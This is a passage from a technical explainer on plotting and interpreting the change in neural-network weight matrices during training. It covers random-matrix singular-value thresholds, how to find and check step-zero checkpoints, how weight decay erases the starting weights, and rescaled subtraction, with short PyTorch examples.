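*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a single gradient step from random starting weights. It studies the first layer of a two-layer network with random inputs, in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and neurons all grow in proportion. The network's output is close to zero at the start, so its error on each example is essentially the label. The paper proves that the gradient over the whole training set is then nearly the outer product of the second-layer weights and the sum of the training inputs, each weighted by its label.

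Whether this outer product is detectable in the *trained* weights depends on the learning rate. For a square matrix, the starting weights have a spectral norm of 2. If the change has a spectral norm θ above 1, one singular value of the trained matrix separates from the others and equals θ + 1/θ. Its direction partly lines up with the linear part of the function the network is meant to learn. The other singular values don't change. If θ is below 1, no singular value separates, and the strongest direction in the trained matrix is unrelated to that function.

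The change in the earlier 4,096 × 4,096 example had a spectral norm of 2 and was almost invisible in a heatmap. By this formula, it would produce a singular value of 2.5, which would be easy to spot in an SVD of the trained weights. A change with a spectral norm of 0.9 would leave the singular values almost unchanged, but its direction would still be by far the strongest in ΔW. Subtracting the starting weights can therefore reveal structure that an SVD of the trained weights misses.

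Ba and colleagues note that, at learning rates where θ stays moderate as the network grows, every entry moves by much less than its starting size. The change becomes visible in individual entries only when the learning rate grows as the square root of the width. These results cover one step with the second layer fixed, while real training takes thousands of steps.

### The total change after training from scratch

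Experiments on complete training runs often find that a few directions of ΔW account for most of the drop in loss. Recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves through a square weight matrix, are a clear example. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network had to remember the sign of the last pulse in each of two channels. They then kept only the strongest singular directions of ΔW, added them to the unchanged W_0, and measured the loss. Between 2 and 10 directions were enough to bring the loss below 5% of its initial value, even though they had trained with Adam.

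They repeated the test on a more practical network, a two-layer LSTM (a type of recurrent network) that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. When they left W_0 intact and kept only 10 directions of ΔW, the network reached its final accuracy. When they truncated the full trained matrix instead, they had to keep more than half of its 256 directions to get close to that accuracy. The task needed only a few directions, but the trained network also depended on its random starting weights, which were spread over all 256.

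Schuessler and colleagues confirmed this dependence in another test by shuffling the entries of W_0 and adding the original ΔW back. Performance dropped sharply unless the starting weights were very weak. So ΔW is a low-rank addition to one particular random matrix, and a picture of ΔW does not show a mechanism that would work without that matrix.

One possible explanation for the low rank comes from a linear network with one input and one output. The first change to its weights is an outer product of the input and output directions, each transformed by W_0. A second direction grows only as the cube of training time, and by the time it is large enough to matter, the network has already learned the task through the first. Harder tasks should leave time for more directions to grow.

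Xu and colleagues predict that when a feedforward network with K classes trains, most of the weight change lies in a subspace of about 2K dimensions that depends only on the starting weights and the first gradient. They also bound how much each step can change the weights outside this subspace. The proof covers two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, full-batch gradient descent and a fixed second layer. In experiments with four-layer networks, the subspace still contained almost all of the squared change under gradient descent. It contained a smaller share, though still a majority, under Adam and under Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. In ReLU networks, the change spread more widely.

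They also trained compressed networks, whose hidden weight matrices were 20 × 20 instead of 784 × 784. Two extra trainable matrices connected these to the full-size input and output layers. On Fashion MNIST, which has ten classes, the compressed networks were nearly as accurate as the full ones if the extra matrices started in the predicted subspace. Starting from a random subspace gave clearly worse results. Their starting weights were about a tenth of the usual size for layers this wide, and the change may not be as concentrated with standard ones.

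The training data also affect the rank of the weights. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tracked the singular values of the weights themselves, not of ΔW, in image, speech and language networks. The largest singular values grew fastest. Networks that had to memorize random labels ended up with a much higher rank than networks trained on the true labels, perhaps because the updates for arbitrary labels have less in common. Weight decay strengthened the trend towards low rank. This may partly be a direct effect of shrinking the random starting values, which give the matrix its initial high rank.

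Language models are the hardest case to judge. They choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so a limit of twice the number of outputs would have no effect. Gurung and Campbell argue that training them from scratch needs high-rank updates, but their own comparison suggests that a low-rank change does almost as well. They trained a model with about half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, once in full and once with LoRA, which freezes W_0 and restricts ΔW to a low rank. With a rank of 128 in layers 896 wide, LoRA reached a loss of 3.051, against 3.022 for full training. The comparison is rough because the embeddings and some small matrices remained fully trainable in the LoRA run, and the learning rates differed. It also shows only that a low-rank change can nearly match full training, and ordinary training may still produce a change with many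 more directions.

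## How to plot a weight change and what each kind of plot shows

Computing a weight change takes one subtraction. Most of the work is finding the right W_0 and choosing a suitable plot, because a pattern that is obvious in one kind of plot can be invisible in another.

### Getting the starting weights

Anyone who trains a network can save its initial weights, W_0, before the first step. In PyTorch this requires a copy, because the optimizer overwrites the weights in place. A variable that only points to the layer's weights will contain the final weights, W_T, after training, so the computed change will be zero everywhere. Saving the random seed takes less space, but it reproduces W_0 only if the software version, the type of hardware and the order of the random draws stay the same.

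For a model someone else trained, the starting weights W_0 have to come from a published step-zero checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before training begins. Most releases contain only the final weights, but some open language models include the starting weights too. Each model in the Pythia family comes with 154 checkpoints, and the model card *pythia 70m* lists step 0 among them. A follow-up project, PolyPythias, adds runs with nine more random seeds at each of five model sizes, with the same checkpoints, according to EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses step-zero checkpoints from reruns of GPT-2 small and medium, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses one from Olmo 3 7B.

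OLMo 2 1B also has a step-zero checkpoint. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) later trained the model again from the same starting weights, W_0, and saved it every 1,000 steps, according to Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*. The two runs differ because training at this scale is not fully deterministic, but the same W_0 can be subtracted from the checkpoints of either run. The larger OLMo 2 7B has no step-zero release. Its first checkpoint comes after a billion training tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). Subtracting that checkpoint still gives a valid weight change, but leaves out the earliest part of training.

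A file labelled "step 0" may not contain the weights that training started from. The PolyPythias include 160-million-parameter models that are supposed to differ from the original Pythia-160M only in their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared these models with the original. At step 0, the Frobenius norm of the difference was about √2 times that of the weights, as it would be for two independent random draws. At step 1, the weights matched the original's exactly. One training step can't make independently drawn weights identical to the original's, so the published step-0 weights are almost certainly not the ones these runs started from. Comparing step 0 with step 1 reveals the mistake, because a single step should hardly change the weights.

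Subtracting the wrong random draw is worse than subtracting nothing. If W_0′ is independent of W_0 and has the same variance, then

W_T − W_0′ = ΔW + (W_0 − W_0′)

Subtracting the wrong draw doubles the noise variance, because the variance of a difference between independent numbers is the sum of their variances. In the earlier 4,096 × 4,096 example, the entries of the outer product were 1/32 the size of the noise in the trained weights. After this subtraction, they are 1/45 the size of the noise.

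### Checking that two checkpoints are related

With fine-tuned models, the equivalent mistake is to subtract the wrong base model. A simple check is to compute the cosine between the two sets of weights, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two Frobenius norms. If the change is roughly perpendicular to W_0 and its Frobenius norm is r times that of W_0, the cosine is about 1/√(1 + r²), or 0.995 for a 10% change. For unrelated matrices the products mostly cancel, so the cosine of two random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices is typically about 1/4,096 in magnitude.

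Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, ran this check on 13 pairs of released models. The cosine was at least 0.99 for all seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-following version. But it was 0.00 over all 112 matrices between the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B and the main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model, the obvious candidate for its parent. The two did not share starting weights. The real parent appears to be the last checkpoint of a later training run, which Ai2 published only as a side branch. Its cosine with the fine-tuned model was 0.995, which is consistent with a change 9.8% as large as the weights.

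The mistake was not visible in the singular values of the wrong difference. Its stable rank was 0.077 of the maximum possible, almost the same as the 0.080 of the real fine-tuning difference and far below the 0.336 of random noise. This is because trained weight matrices have strong directions of their own, and subtracting one unrelated matrix from another keeps both sets. The size of the difference is a better warning sign, since two unrelated matrices with the same Frobenius norm differ by about √2 times that norm.

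Related models can have a low cosine. Altaf found values from 0.20 to 0.60 for models that developers had trained much further to specialize in mathematics or code. Even 0.20 is about 800 times the typical chance value for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Converting a model between file formats can reorder its neurons, which can bring the cosine of related matrices close to zero. The check should leave out the scaling factors of normalization layers, which usually start at 1 and so look similar even in unrelated models.

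### Drawing the heatmap

In PyTorch, the whole procedure for one layer is short:

```python
W0 = layer.weight.detach().cpu().double().clone()   # before training
# ... train the network ...
WT = layer.weight.detach().cpu().double()
dW = (WT - W0).numpy()
limit = np.percentile(np.abs(dW), 99)
plt.imshow(dW, cmap="PiYG", vmin=-limit, vmax=limit)
```

The code converts both matrices to 64-bit numbers so that the subtraction adds no noticeable rounding error. The conversion can't restore any digits lost when the weights were saved in low precision.

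The last line sets colour limits at equal distances from zero. Without them, Matplotlib stretches the colours from the smallest entry to the largest. If the entries run from −0.001 to 0.003, the neutral colour marks 0.001, and weights that did not change look as though they decreased. The videos in *Inside Neural Network Training* use the same colour map for the weights of small convolutional networks, with purple for negative values, white for zero and green for positive ones. They show the size of the update at each step separately, which helps viewers see when a layer is active but, like Agrawal and colleagues' layer measurements, does not show the total change.

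The code sets the limit of the colour scale to the 99th percentile of the absolute changes, so about 1% of the cells get one of the two end colours. Using the largest change instead can leave the picture almost blank, because a few weights often change far more than the rest. The caption should give the largest change, since the colours don't show it.

A plot of several layers can use one colour scale for all of them or a separate scale for each matrix. A shared scale shows which layers changed most, but it may hide patterns in the others. Suppose the entry size of the change is 0.005 in one layer and 0.0005 in another. On a shared scale from −0.015 to 0.015 with 256 colours, a typical entry in the second layer is only about four colour steps from zero. Separate scales make both patterns visible, but they also make a negligible change look as strong as a large one. Printing the entry size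 of ΔW and of W_0 next to each panel mostly solves this problem.

The order of the neurons affects how clearly a plot of a large matrix shows the plaid pattern of an outer product. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has more cells than most screens have pixels, so the plotting software has to skip or average some. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 cells makes independent noise four times weaker, but if neighbouring neurons have unrelated signs, it weakens the plaid about as much. Sorting the rows by the leading u of ΔW and the columns by the leading v puts equal signs together, so averaging barely weakens the plaid.

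However, sorting can also create a pattern. If we sort a random matrix by its own leading singular vectors and average over blocks, it too shows four quadrants of alternating colour. We can measure how strong the quadrants get by chance by sorting and averaging a noise matrix in the same way. It is safer to order the neurons by something other than the matrix in the picture, such as the class of images that activates each neuron most. Sorting should also preserve any existing order that carries meaning. For example, the rows of a transformer's attention matrices come in blocks, one for each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), so it makes sense to sort only within a block.

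The inputs to the first layer of an image network also have a meaningful order, so each row of ΔW can be plotted as an image. All neurons should share a colour scale. Otherwise, a neuron that never received a gradient, and whose weights only shrank slightly through weight decay, will appear as a full-contrast image of its random initial weights.

A different layout fits a whole network into one picture. *WeightScope* (Gerg, 2026) arranges the weights along a Hilbert curve, a winding line that fills a square and keeps neighbouring points close together. The picture updates during training and can show the weights, the absolute size of their changes, or the absolute size of their gradients. This works well for seeing which parts of a network with 20 million weights are changing. It works less well for finding outer products, because absolute values remove the signs and, if the curve goes through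 a matrix row by row, each row becomes a compact patch while the entries of a column are scattered.

### Why not plot the relative change of each weight

Plotting each entry of ΔW as a percentage of the matching entry of W_0 is misleading because random starting weights cluster around zero. Dividing by a number near zero can give a huge percentage even when the weight changed little.

In the 4,096 × 4,096 example, every weight changes by 1/2,048, up or down. If the starting weights are normally distributed, about 2.5% of them are smaller in size than the change, so around 420,000 cells show a relative change of more than 100%. The largest ratio is typically in the hundreds of thousands. Dividing by the starting weights also scrambles the signs of the changes, because the starting weights have random signs. The heatmap therefore mostly shows 1/W_0.

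The ratio is undefined for weights that start at exactly zero, as biases often do. Dividing the whole matrix by a single number, the entry size of W_0, gives a relative scale without these problems.

### What the other plots show

A heatmap is one of several useful plots. The last column of this table describes how each would show the same example, the change 2uvᵀ with entries of equal size.

| Plot | Good for finding | Leaves out | The example |
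|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of ΔW | Stripes, blank rows and columns, single large changes | Weak patterns spread over many entries | A clear plaid |
| Row and column norms of ΔW | Neurons and inputs whose weights changed most | Signs, and how rows and columns combine | Two flat lines |
| Leading SVD components of ΔW | Patterns shared by many neurons | Everything in the weaker components | The exact pattern |
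| Final against starting weights | Shrinkage, sign changes, outliers | Where in the matrix each weight is | Two lines beside the diagonal |
| Singular values of ΔW | The number and strength of directions | What the directions are | A single value of 2 |

The norm of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It combines thousands of small changes, so it can reveal a neuron that doesn't stand out in the heatmap. In a matrix of independent random changes with 4,096 columns, row norms vary by only about 1%, so a row with a norm 10% above the others is very unlikely to be chance. A norm of zero means that the weights of that neuron or input never changed. In the first layer, the column norms form an image that shows where in the input the weights changed. But norms don't show patterns that affect all neurons equally, like the one in the example.

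An SVD component is best drawn as its two lists, u for the neurons and v for the inputs. In the first layer, v can be reshaped into an image. Flipping the signs of both lists gives the same component, so positive and negative have no meaning by themselves. Components can also mix separate patterns. Suppose training adds (1, 1, 0) to one neuron's weights and (0, 1, 1) to another's. The leading component has an input pattern proportional to (1, 2, 1), and the second has one proportional to (1, 0, −1). Neither pattern matches what either neuron learned, because SVD components must be perpendicular and the two learned patterns overlap.

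The leading component may also be a small part of the change. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 10,000 example instructions. On average, the leading component of a matrix's weight change held 4.2% of the sum of squared entries, compared with 0.6% in random noise. The component was far stronger than chance would produce, but a picture of it would still leave out about 96% of the change. The caption should state how much is left out.

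A plot of final against starting weights shows whether the change depends on where a weight started. With hundreds of thousands of points, an ordinary scatter plot becomes a solid blob. Jesus and colleagues instead plotted the distribution of final values for each starting value, marking the median and the middle half. To fit lines, they used running totals over the sorted weights, which are less sensitive to random fluctuations than binning. A slope well below 1 suggests that weight decay has shrunk the starting weights, W_0, in which case it may be better to rescale W_0 before subtracting it from the final weights.

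This plot doesn't show coordination between weights. If we shuffle the weights within the matrix, keeping each starting value with its final value, the plot stays the same, but any stripes in the heatmap disappear.

Singular values leave out the directions of a change, which can determine whether it helps or harms the model. Altaf took Qwen3-0.6B, another small language model, and added changes in random directions with the same singular values as its real post-training change, so plots of the singular values would be identical for the real and random changes. With the random changes, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. With the real change, which turns it into the released instruction-following model, it scored 64.5%, though with a different prompt format.

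### When the change shows up in the singular values of the trained weights

Without W_0, we can still compute the singular values of the trained weights and look for any that are too large to be noise. Ba and colleagues' threshold for a single gradient step is a special case of a general result. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved how adding a few independent outer products to a large random matrix affects its singular values and vectors.

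In a square n × n matrix of independent normal entries with variance 1/n, the largest singular value is about 2. The threshold is again 1, so an added outer product of strength θ stands out only if θ exceeds 1, and it then appears as a singular value of about θ + 1/θ. The theorem also covers the directions, which are harder to recover than the strength. The squared overlap is the square of the dot product between the true u and the matching u from the SVD of the trained weights, both of length 1. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 1/n for unrelated directions. Above the threshold, it approaches 1 − 1/θ² as n grows, and the same formula holds for v.

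| Strength θ of the change | Largest singular value of W_T | Squared overlap with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 |

The change with θ = 0.9 is hidden. The one with θ = 1.5 produces a singular value of 1.5 + 0.67 = 2.17, which stands out from the edge at 2. But a squared overlap of 0.56 means the direction is still about 42° off, so a picture of it would mix the learned pattern with noise. Subtracting W_0 recovers the exact strength and directions in both cases.

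Subtracting the wrong random draw causes problems here too, because it raises the edge of the noise from 2 to 2.83 and the threshold from 1 to √2. A change with θ = 1.5 would then produce a singular value of 2.833, just above the edge of 2.828.

The threshold is lower for rectangular matrices. For n rows and m columns, with n no greater than m and entries of variance 1/m, the threshold is the fourth root of n/m, and the noise's singular values extend up to 1 + √(n/m). In a layer with 1,024 neurons and 4,096 inputs, the threshold is 0.71 and the noise extends up to 1.5. A change of strength 0.9, invisible in the square layer, produces a singular value of 1.54 here. The squared overlap is 0.47 for the neurons' direction and 0.28 for the inputs' direction, so the input pattern would still be hard to recognize.

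These formulas assume that the added matrix is independent of the noise. Real weight changes aren't, because the backward signal depends on the layer's output, which depends on W_0. The threshold is therefore a rough guide at best for real networks. For example, if a change of strength 0.9 lies exactly along the strongest direction of W_0, which has strength 2, the two add up to 2.9, which is easy to see even though 0.9 is below the threshold.

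In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) developed a version of the theory for weight changes that depend on W_0 as they do under gradient descent. It predicts that in very wide networks, with the number of steps and batch size fixed, the bulk of the singular values stays in place while a few separate from it. They found this pattern in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and it looked similar at widths from 256 to 2,048.

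But for tasks with many possible outputs, such as classifying ImageNet images or predicting the next token of a text, training reshaped the whole bulk instead of adding a few large values. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) shows a mixture of the two. Before training, the singular values of its network match the random-matrix prediction. After 400 batches, the bulk has shifted upwards and a shoulder of larger values extends past the edge.

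The stripes from a nonzero average input can produce a large singular value, so *From SGD to Spectra* goes too far when it interprets the values past the edge of the bulk as learned features. When the whole bulk moves, a singular value inside it may come from the starting weights, the change or both. Subtracting W_0 from W_T separates the change from the starting weights, which can't be done with the singular values of W_T alone.

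## When the starting weights are the wrong thing to subtract

Subtracting the starting weights W_0 makes a picture clearer only if the trained weights still contain W_0. Long training with weight decay can shrink that random component to almost nothing, and subtracting W_0 at full size then adds noise to a picture that had very little.

### How weight decay erases the start

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, combine the factor of 1 − ηλ by which AdamW shrinks every weight at each step with the gradient updates. Over a whole run, their formula amounts to

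W_T = c·W_0 + G

where c is the product of all the factors 1 − ηλ, and G is the sum of the updates, each shrunk by the decay that came after it. When ηλ is small, c is close to exp(−Σηλ), with the sum running over the steps.

Language models typically use λ = 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025). With a constant learning rate of η = 0.0003, weight decay then removes 0.003% of every weight at each step. That leaves 74% of W_0 after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000.

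The trained weights are cW_0 + G, where W_0 is the starting noise, so the plain weight change is ΔW = G − (1 − c)W_0. ΔW therefore still contains 1 − c times the starting noise, with its sign flipped.

| Steps | Starting noise in W_T | Starting noise in ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% | 26% |
| 23,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 22% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 95% |

Subtracting the starting weights stops helping once Σηλ passes 0.69 (ln 2), which takes about 23,000 steps here. After that, the trained weights themselves give a cleaner picture.

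Suppose G is the outer product of strength 2 from the earlier 4,096 × 4,096 example. After 100,000 steps, its entries are 63% as large as the noise left in the trained weights, so its plaid is easy to see. After we subtract all of W_0, G's entries are only about 3% as large as the noise in the result. The plaid is then about as hard to see as it would have been in the trained weights if W_0 had never decayed.

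The share of W_0 that survives depends on the sum of the learning rates, and so on the schedule. Bergsma and colleagues recommend lowering the learning rate linearly to zero, which halves its average. With a peak of 0.0003, 22% of W_0 would then survive 100,000 steps instead of 5%. Under the version of the maximal update parametrization that they use with AdamW, hidden layers get a learning rate inversely proportional to their width. A model four times as wide then takes four times as many steps to shrink the starting weights in those layers by the same factor, unless λ increases to compensate.

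Weight decay also shrinks the early updates. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes the trained weights as a moving average of past updates, with a time scale of 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 33,000 in the example. After that many steps, an update has shrunk by nearly two thirds. So even with W_0 perfectly removed, a picture of G mostly shows the later part of a long run. Subtracting a checkpoint from the middle of training doesn't solve this, because the checkpoint's weights also decay after that point.

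### Subtracting a rescaled copy

The remedy is to subtract only as much of W_0 as is left:

W_T − cW_0, with c = ⟨W_T, W_0⟩ / ‖W_0‖²

Here ⟨W_T, W_0⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖W_0‖ is the Frobenius norm. This is a least-squares fit, so no other value of c leaves a remainder with a smaller Frobenius norm. It adds one line to the plotting code from the previous section and changes another:

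```python
c = (WT * W0).sum() / (W0 * W0).sum()
dW = (WT - c * W0).numpy()
```

If four weights start at (1, −1, 1, −1), weight decay halves them, and the updates add 0.2 to each, they end at (0.7, −0.3, 0.7, −0.3). Fitting the final weights as c times the starting weights gives c = 2/4 = 0.5, and subtracting half of the starting weights leaves (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which is what the updates added. Subtracting the full starting weights gives (−0.3, 0.7, −0.3, 0.7), which looks like a learned alternating pattern but is mostly the starting weights with their signs reversed.

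The fit is very precise for large matrices. If G is unrelated to W_0 and about as large, chance overlap between them shifts c by only about 1/4,096 in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

But G may well be related to W_0, because every gradient depends on the current weights. The fit removes everything proportional to W_0, including any part that training added. For example, Jesus and colleagues found that large starting weights tended to grow, and the fit would remove part of that growth. If the learning rates and λ are known, the decay product can be computed separately and compared with the fitted c. If c is well above the product, the updates probably reinforced the starting weights, and if it is well below, they probably worked against them.

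A fitted c near zero can mean either that training erased W_0 or that the file contains the wrong random draw. If half of W_0 should have survived according to the decay product, the wrong draw is the more likely explanation.

Fine-tuning runs are usually too short for weight decay to shrink the base model's weights much. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, 1,000 steps shrink them by 0.1%. This shrinkage is still worth checking if the fine-tuning difference is only a fraction of a percent of the weights.

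### How much of the start survives in language models

In large language models, probably very little of W_0 remains by the end of training. Bordt and colleagues computed the decay product for three training runs. A model with 124 million parameters still had a noticeable share of its starting weights at the end. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to about zero, as had those from the first 10% in Llama 3 405B, assuming a λ of 0.1. W_0 is older than these updates, so it must have decayed at least as much. Subtracting the step-zero weights from either large model would therefore add almost the full starting noise to the picture.

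*Power Lines* (2025) expresses AdamW's time scale as a fraction of the training run, B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size and D is the number of training tokens. At a constant learning rate, the share of W_0 that survives the run is e^(−ηλD/B). A time scale as long as the run leaves 37%, and one a fifth as long leaves 0.7%. *Power Lines* hypothesizes that the best fraction falls as models train on more tokens per parameter. If so, well-tuned small models trained on very many tokens should retain the least of W_0.

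All of these shares are calculated from training settings, not measured from the weights. Bordt and colleagues tested the decay product against the forgetting of *training data*. They took a 124-million-parameter model that had seen some benchmark questions 144 times and continued training it on other text with four values of λ. At every value, its advantage on those questions faded faster than the decay product. This doesn't settle what happens to W_0, which the updates could also reinforce. Pythia and OLMo 2 1B have step-zero checkpoints, so the share of W_0 that remains can be measured directly by fitting c for each matrix and comparing it with the decay product.

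Starting weights can also lose their influence without weight decay. Das and colleagues measured how much the test accuracy of a small residual network varied with the scale of its starting weights. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the spread was 17.4 percentage points when Σηλ was 0.94 and less than 1 point when it was 4.7, ignoring the learning-rate schedule in both sums. But Adam without weight decay had a spread of only 4.3 points, compared with 26.5 for SGD at the same low learning rate, possibly because updates can outgrow W_0 without shrinking it. In that case c stays near 1 and plain subtraction is still correct, though it makes little visible difference.

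The starting weights can also leave traces in a model's behaviour. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random token sequences to untrained transformers. A GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens predicted the same token after up to 10.2% of the sequences. The token varied with the random seed. The researchers trace this bias to activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs differently, which pushes the representations of all inputs towards one random direction, and to attention, which strengthens the effect by averaging over tokens. The bias was far weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, which predicted its most frequent token after less than 0.1% of the sequences.

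Li and colleagues report that these biases persist through training, and use them to tell apart models that differ only in their random seed. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers could identify which of several models had written a text when the models differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of their training data. However, the models' outputs converged over checkpoints from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens. The two results may be compatible, since training constrains a model's ordinary text much more than its response to random tokens.

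Neither result shows that the entries of W_0 persist in the trained weights. Early in training, the random start can determine which neuron takes on which role, and later updates can build on that assignment long after W_0 has decayed. A model can therefore be traced to its seed even when its fitted c is zero.

### When training amplifies the start

Weight decay shrinks W_0 evenly in all directions. Training can also stretch W_0 along a few directions, and ΔW then contains part of W_0 even without weight decay. Guth, Ménard and colleagues found this stretching in a scattering network with seven hidden layers, trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 (*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, 2023). A scattering network is a convolutional network with fixed spatial filters, so training only adjusts how it combines channels.

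One experiment tracked each neuron's weight during training along the main input directions of a layer's final weights. The weights grew a lot along the leading directions but stayed in nearly the same proportions across neurons, so a neuron that started with twice as much weight along a direction as another ended with about twice as much. The weights changed less along weaker directions.

If training multiplies the weights along a single direction e (a list of length 1) by a factor a, then

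ΔW = (a − 1)(W_0e)eᵀ

This is an outer product, like the learned changes in earlier examples. Its input pattern, e, comes from training, but its neuron pattern, W_0e, is each neuron's random initial response to e. Suppose two neurons start with weights (0.5, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0.8), and training quadruples the first weight of each. The changes are (1.5, 0) and (−0.6, 0), in the same ratio as the first weights' starting values. The difference between these changes is entirely due to the random draw, but in a heatmap of ΔW the first neuron seems to have learned more, and in the opposite direction.

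This may help explain why performance dropped when Schuessler and colleagues added ΔW to a shuffled W_0. If the neuron pattern of ΔW is copied from the original W_0, it no longer matches once W_0 is shuffled.

Rescaled subtraction makes things worse here. Suppose training stretches 30 of a layer's 512 input directions fourfold and leaves the others alone. The fitted c is about (30 × 4 + 482)/512 = 1.18, so subtracting cW_0 leaves −0.18 times the starting noise in the 482 unchanged directions, where plain subtraction would leave nothing. A c above 1 is a useful warning, since weight decay alone can't produce it.

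Because the stretching barely changes the neurons' proportions, whitening can undo it. Whitening rescales the trained weights so that they have equal variance in every direction, and Guth and colleagues report that this practically recovers the random start. They estimated the variances for these tests by averaging over 50 networks. The whitened weights matched pure noise well but not perfectly. In layer 2, 2% of their squared singular values fell outside the range expected of a random matrix, compared with 4% in layer 4 and 8% in layer 6. Before whitening, more than a quarter of layer 6's fell outside it.

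Guth and colleagues also tested whether the individual neurons matter. They drew new random weights with the same variances and directions as the trained ones, adjusting each layer to the new random layer before it. At the largest width, these networks reached 85% accuracy, or 89% with a retrained output layer, against 92% for the trained network. So most of what the layers had learned was in the directions and how far training stretched the weights along them. The margin over untrained features is modest. They cite accuracies below 83% for most fixed convolutional methods, but 90% for one.

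For a network like this, plotting the leading input directions of ΔW makes more sense than plotting the full heatmap, whose rows mix those directions with the random starting weights. Different starting weights also rotate the directions in the next layer, so the rotations have to be matched before comparing hidden layers between seeds.

It is unclear how far this extends to ordinary networks. The Gaussian model behind the resampling test worked poorly in narrow networks and was inadequate on ImageNet at practical widths. Guth and colleagues also say that the model relies critically on the fixed spatial filters. Standard convolutional networks learn filters that specialize in particular orientations and frequencies, and stretching one cloud of random weights can't reproduce that specialization.

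### Optimizers that change every direction

Bernstein and Newhouse study *dualized* gradient descent, which replaces all the singular values of each gradient with a single common value. Unlike ordinary updates, the resulting updates act about equally strongly along many directions, so their entries need not be small. The method approximates the replacement with a fast iteration that avoids computing an SVD, and Muon uses the same kind of iteration.

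A dualized update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have a stable rank of 4,096, four times that of a random start. If the two have the same spectral norm, the update's entries are twice as large as the starting values. A single outer product with that spectral norm would have entries only 1/32 as large as the starting values. Even if each dualized update has only 1% of the start's spectral norm, the entries of their sum become as large as the starting values after 50 updates in the same direction, or about 2,500 in unrelated directions.

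Bernstein and Newhouse tested this with a version of the stamped-letter experiment. In a hidden layer 1,024 neurons wide, they set the weights that form the letter "a" to zero. They then trained the network on CIFAR-10 with dualized descent for 1,000 steps, using batches of 1,024 images and ten learning rates. For comparison, they ran ordinary gradient descent with every update scaled so that both methods became unstable at the same learning rate, about 1.1. Dualized descent erased the letter at the highest stable learning rate and reached higher training accuracy than ordinary descent.

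At a learning rate of 1, a single dualized update changes individual weights in this network by up to a third of a typical starting value, so it is not surprising that 1,000 updates hid the letter. The result shows that individual weights in a wide network can move far from their starting values, but not that they do so in every model trained with Muon. The test used a simpler optimizer, and the letter disappeared only at the highest stable learning rate.

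Without weight decay, all of W_0 may still be there under much larger changes, even when the letter is buried. Subtracting it is then still correct, but the picture may be no easier to read. Dualizing makes all of a gradient's directions equally strong, including the weakest, which may be mostly noise from the choice of batch. A heatmap of one such update can look as random as W_0, and stripes appear only if some directions recur over many steps. An SVD of the total change is a better way to look for those directions.

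### Starting from tiny weights

Another option is to start from random weights so small that they don't need to be subtracted. In *Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Gabella (2019) trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST, starting from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.000001, about 36,000 times smaller than the usual rule would give.

Once the weights grow, W_0 is not visible in any picture of them. Even then, Gabella describes the neurons' 28 × 28 weight images as rather homogeneous. Digit shapes appeared in the differences between the images of neurons with similar weights. These differences looked like white noise early in training and gradually turned into digits. Across the layer, the shapes changed smoothly from a 1 to a 3 to a 0.

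This is probably because neurons with almost identical starting weights receive almost identical updates, so their weights share a large component. The starting weights are tiny, so there is no need to subtract W_0, but the shared component still has to be subtracted before plotting. Subtracting the layer's average row from every row should have a similar effect.

Tiny starting weights also make training slow. Gabella's network stayed at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, for about 27 passes through the data before jumping to around 40% and later 80%. It would have reached about 96% with more training. Plain networks with many layers may not train at all from such a start, as the earlier ten-layer example showed. The scale of the starting weights affects whether a network learns features, so a network that starts with tiny weights may learn something different from one that starts with ordinary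 weights.

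## What lazy training implies for reading weights

A network with large starting weights can fit its training data while its hidden neurons keep responding to almost the same inputs as before training. Researchers call this lazy training. It makes pictures of weight changes harder to interpret, because a lazily trained layer's weight changes can be full of recognizable shapes even though the layer learned no new features.

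### The linear approximation

If every weight changes only a little, the output of a network changes by roughly the sum of the weights' separate effects:

f(x; W_0 + ΔW) ≈ f(x; W_0) + ∇f(x; W_0)·ΔW

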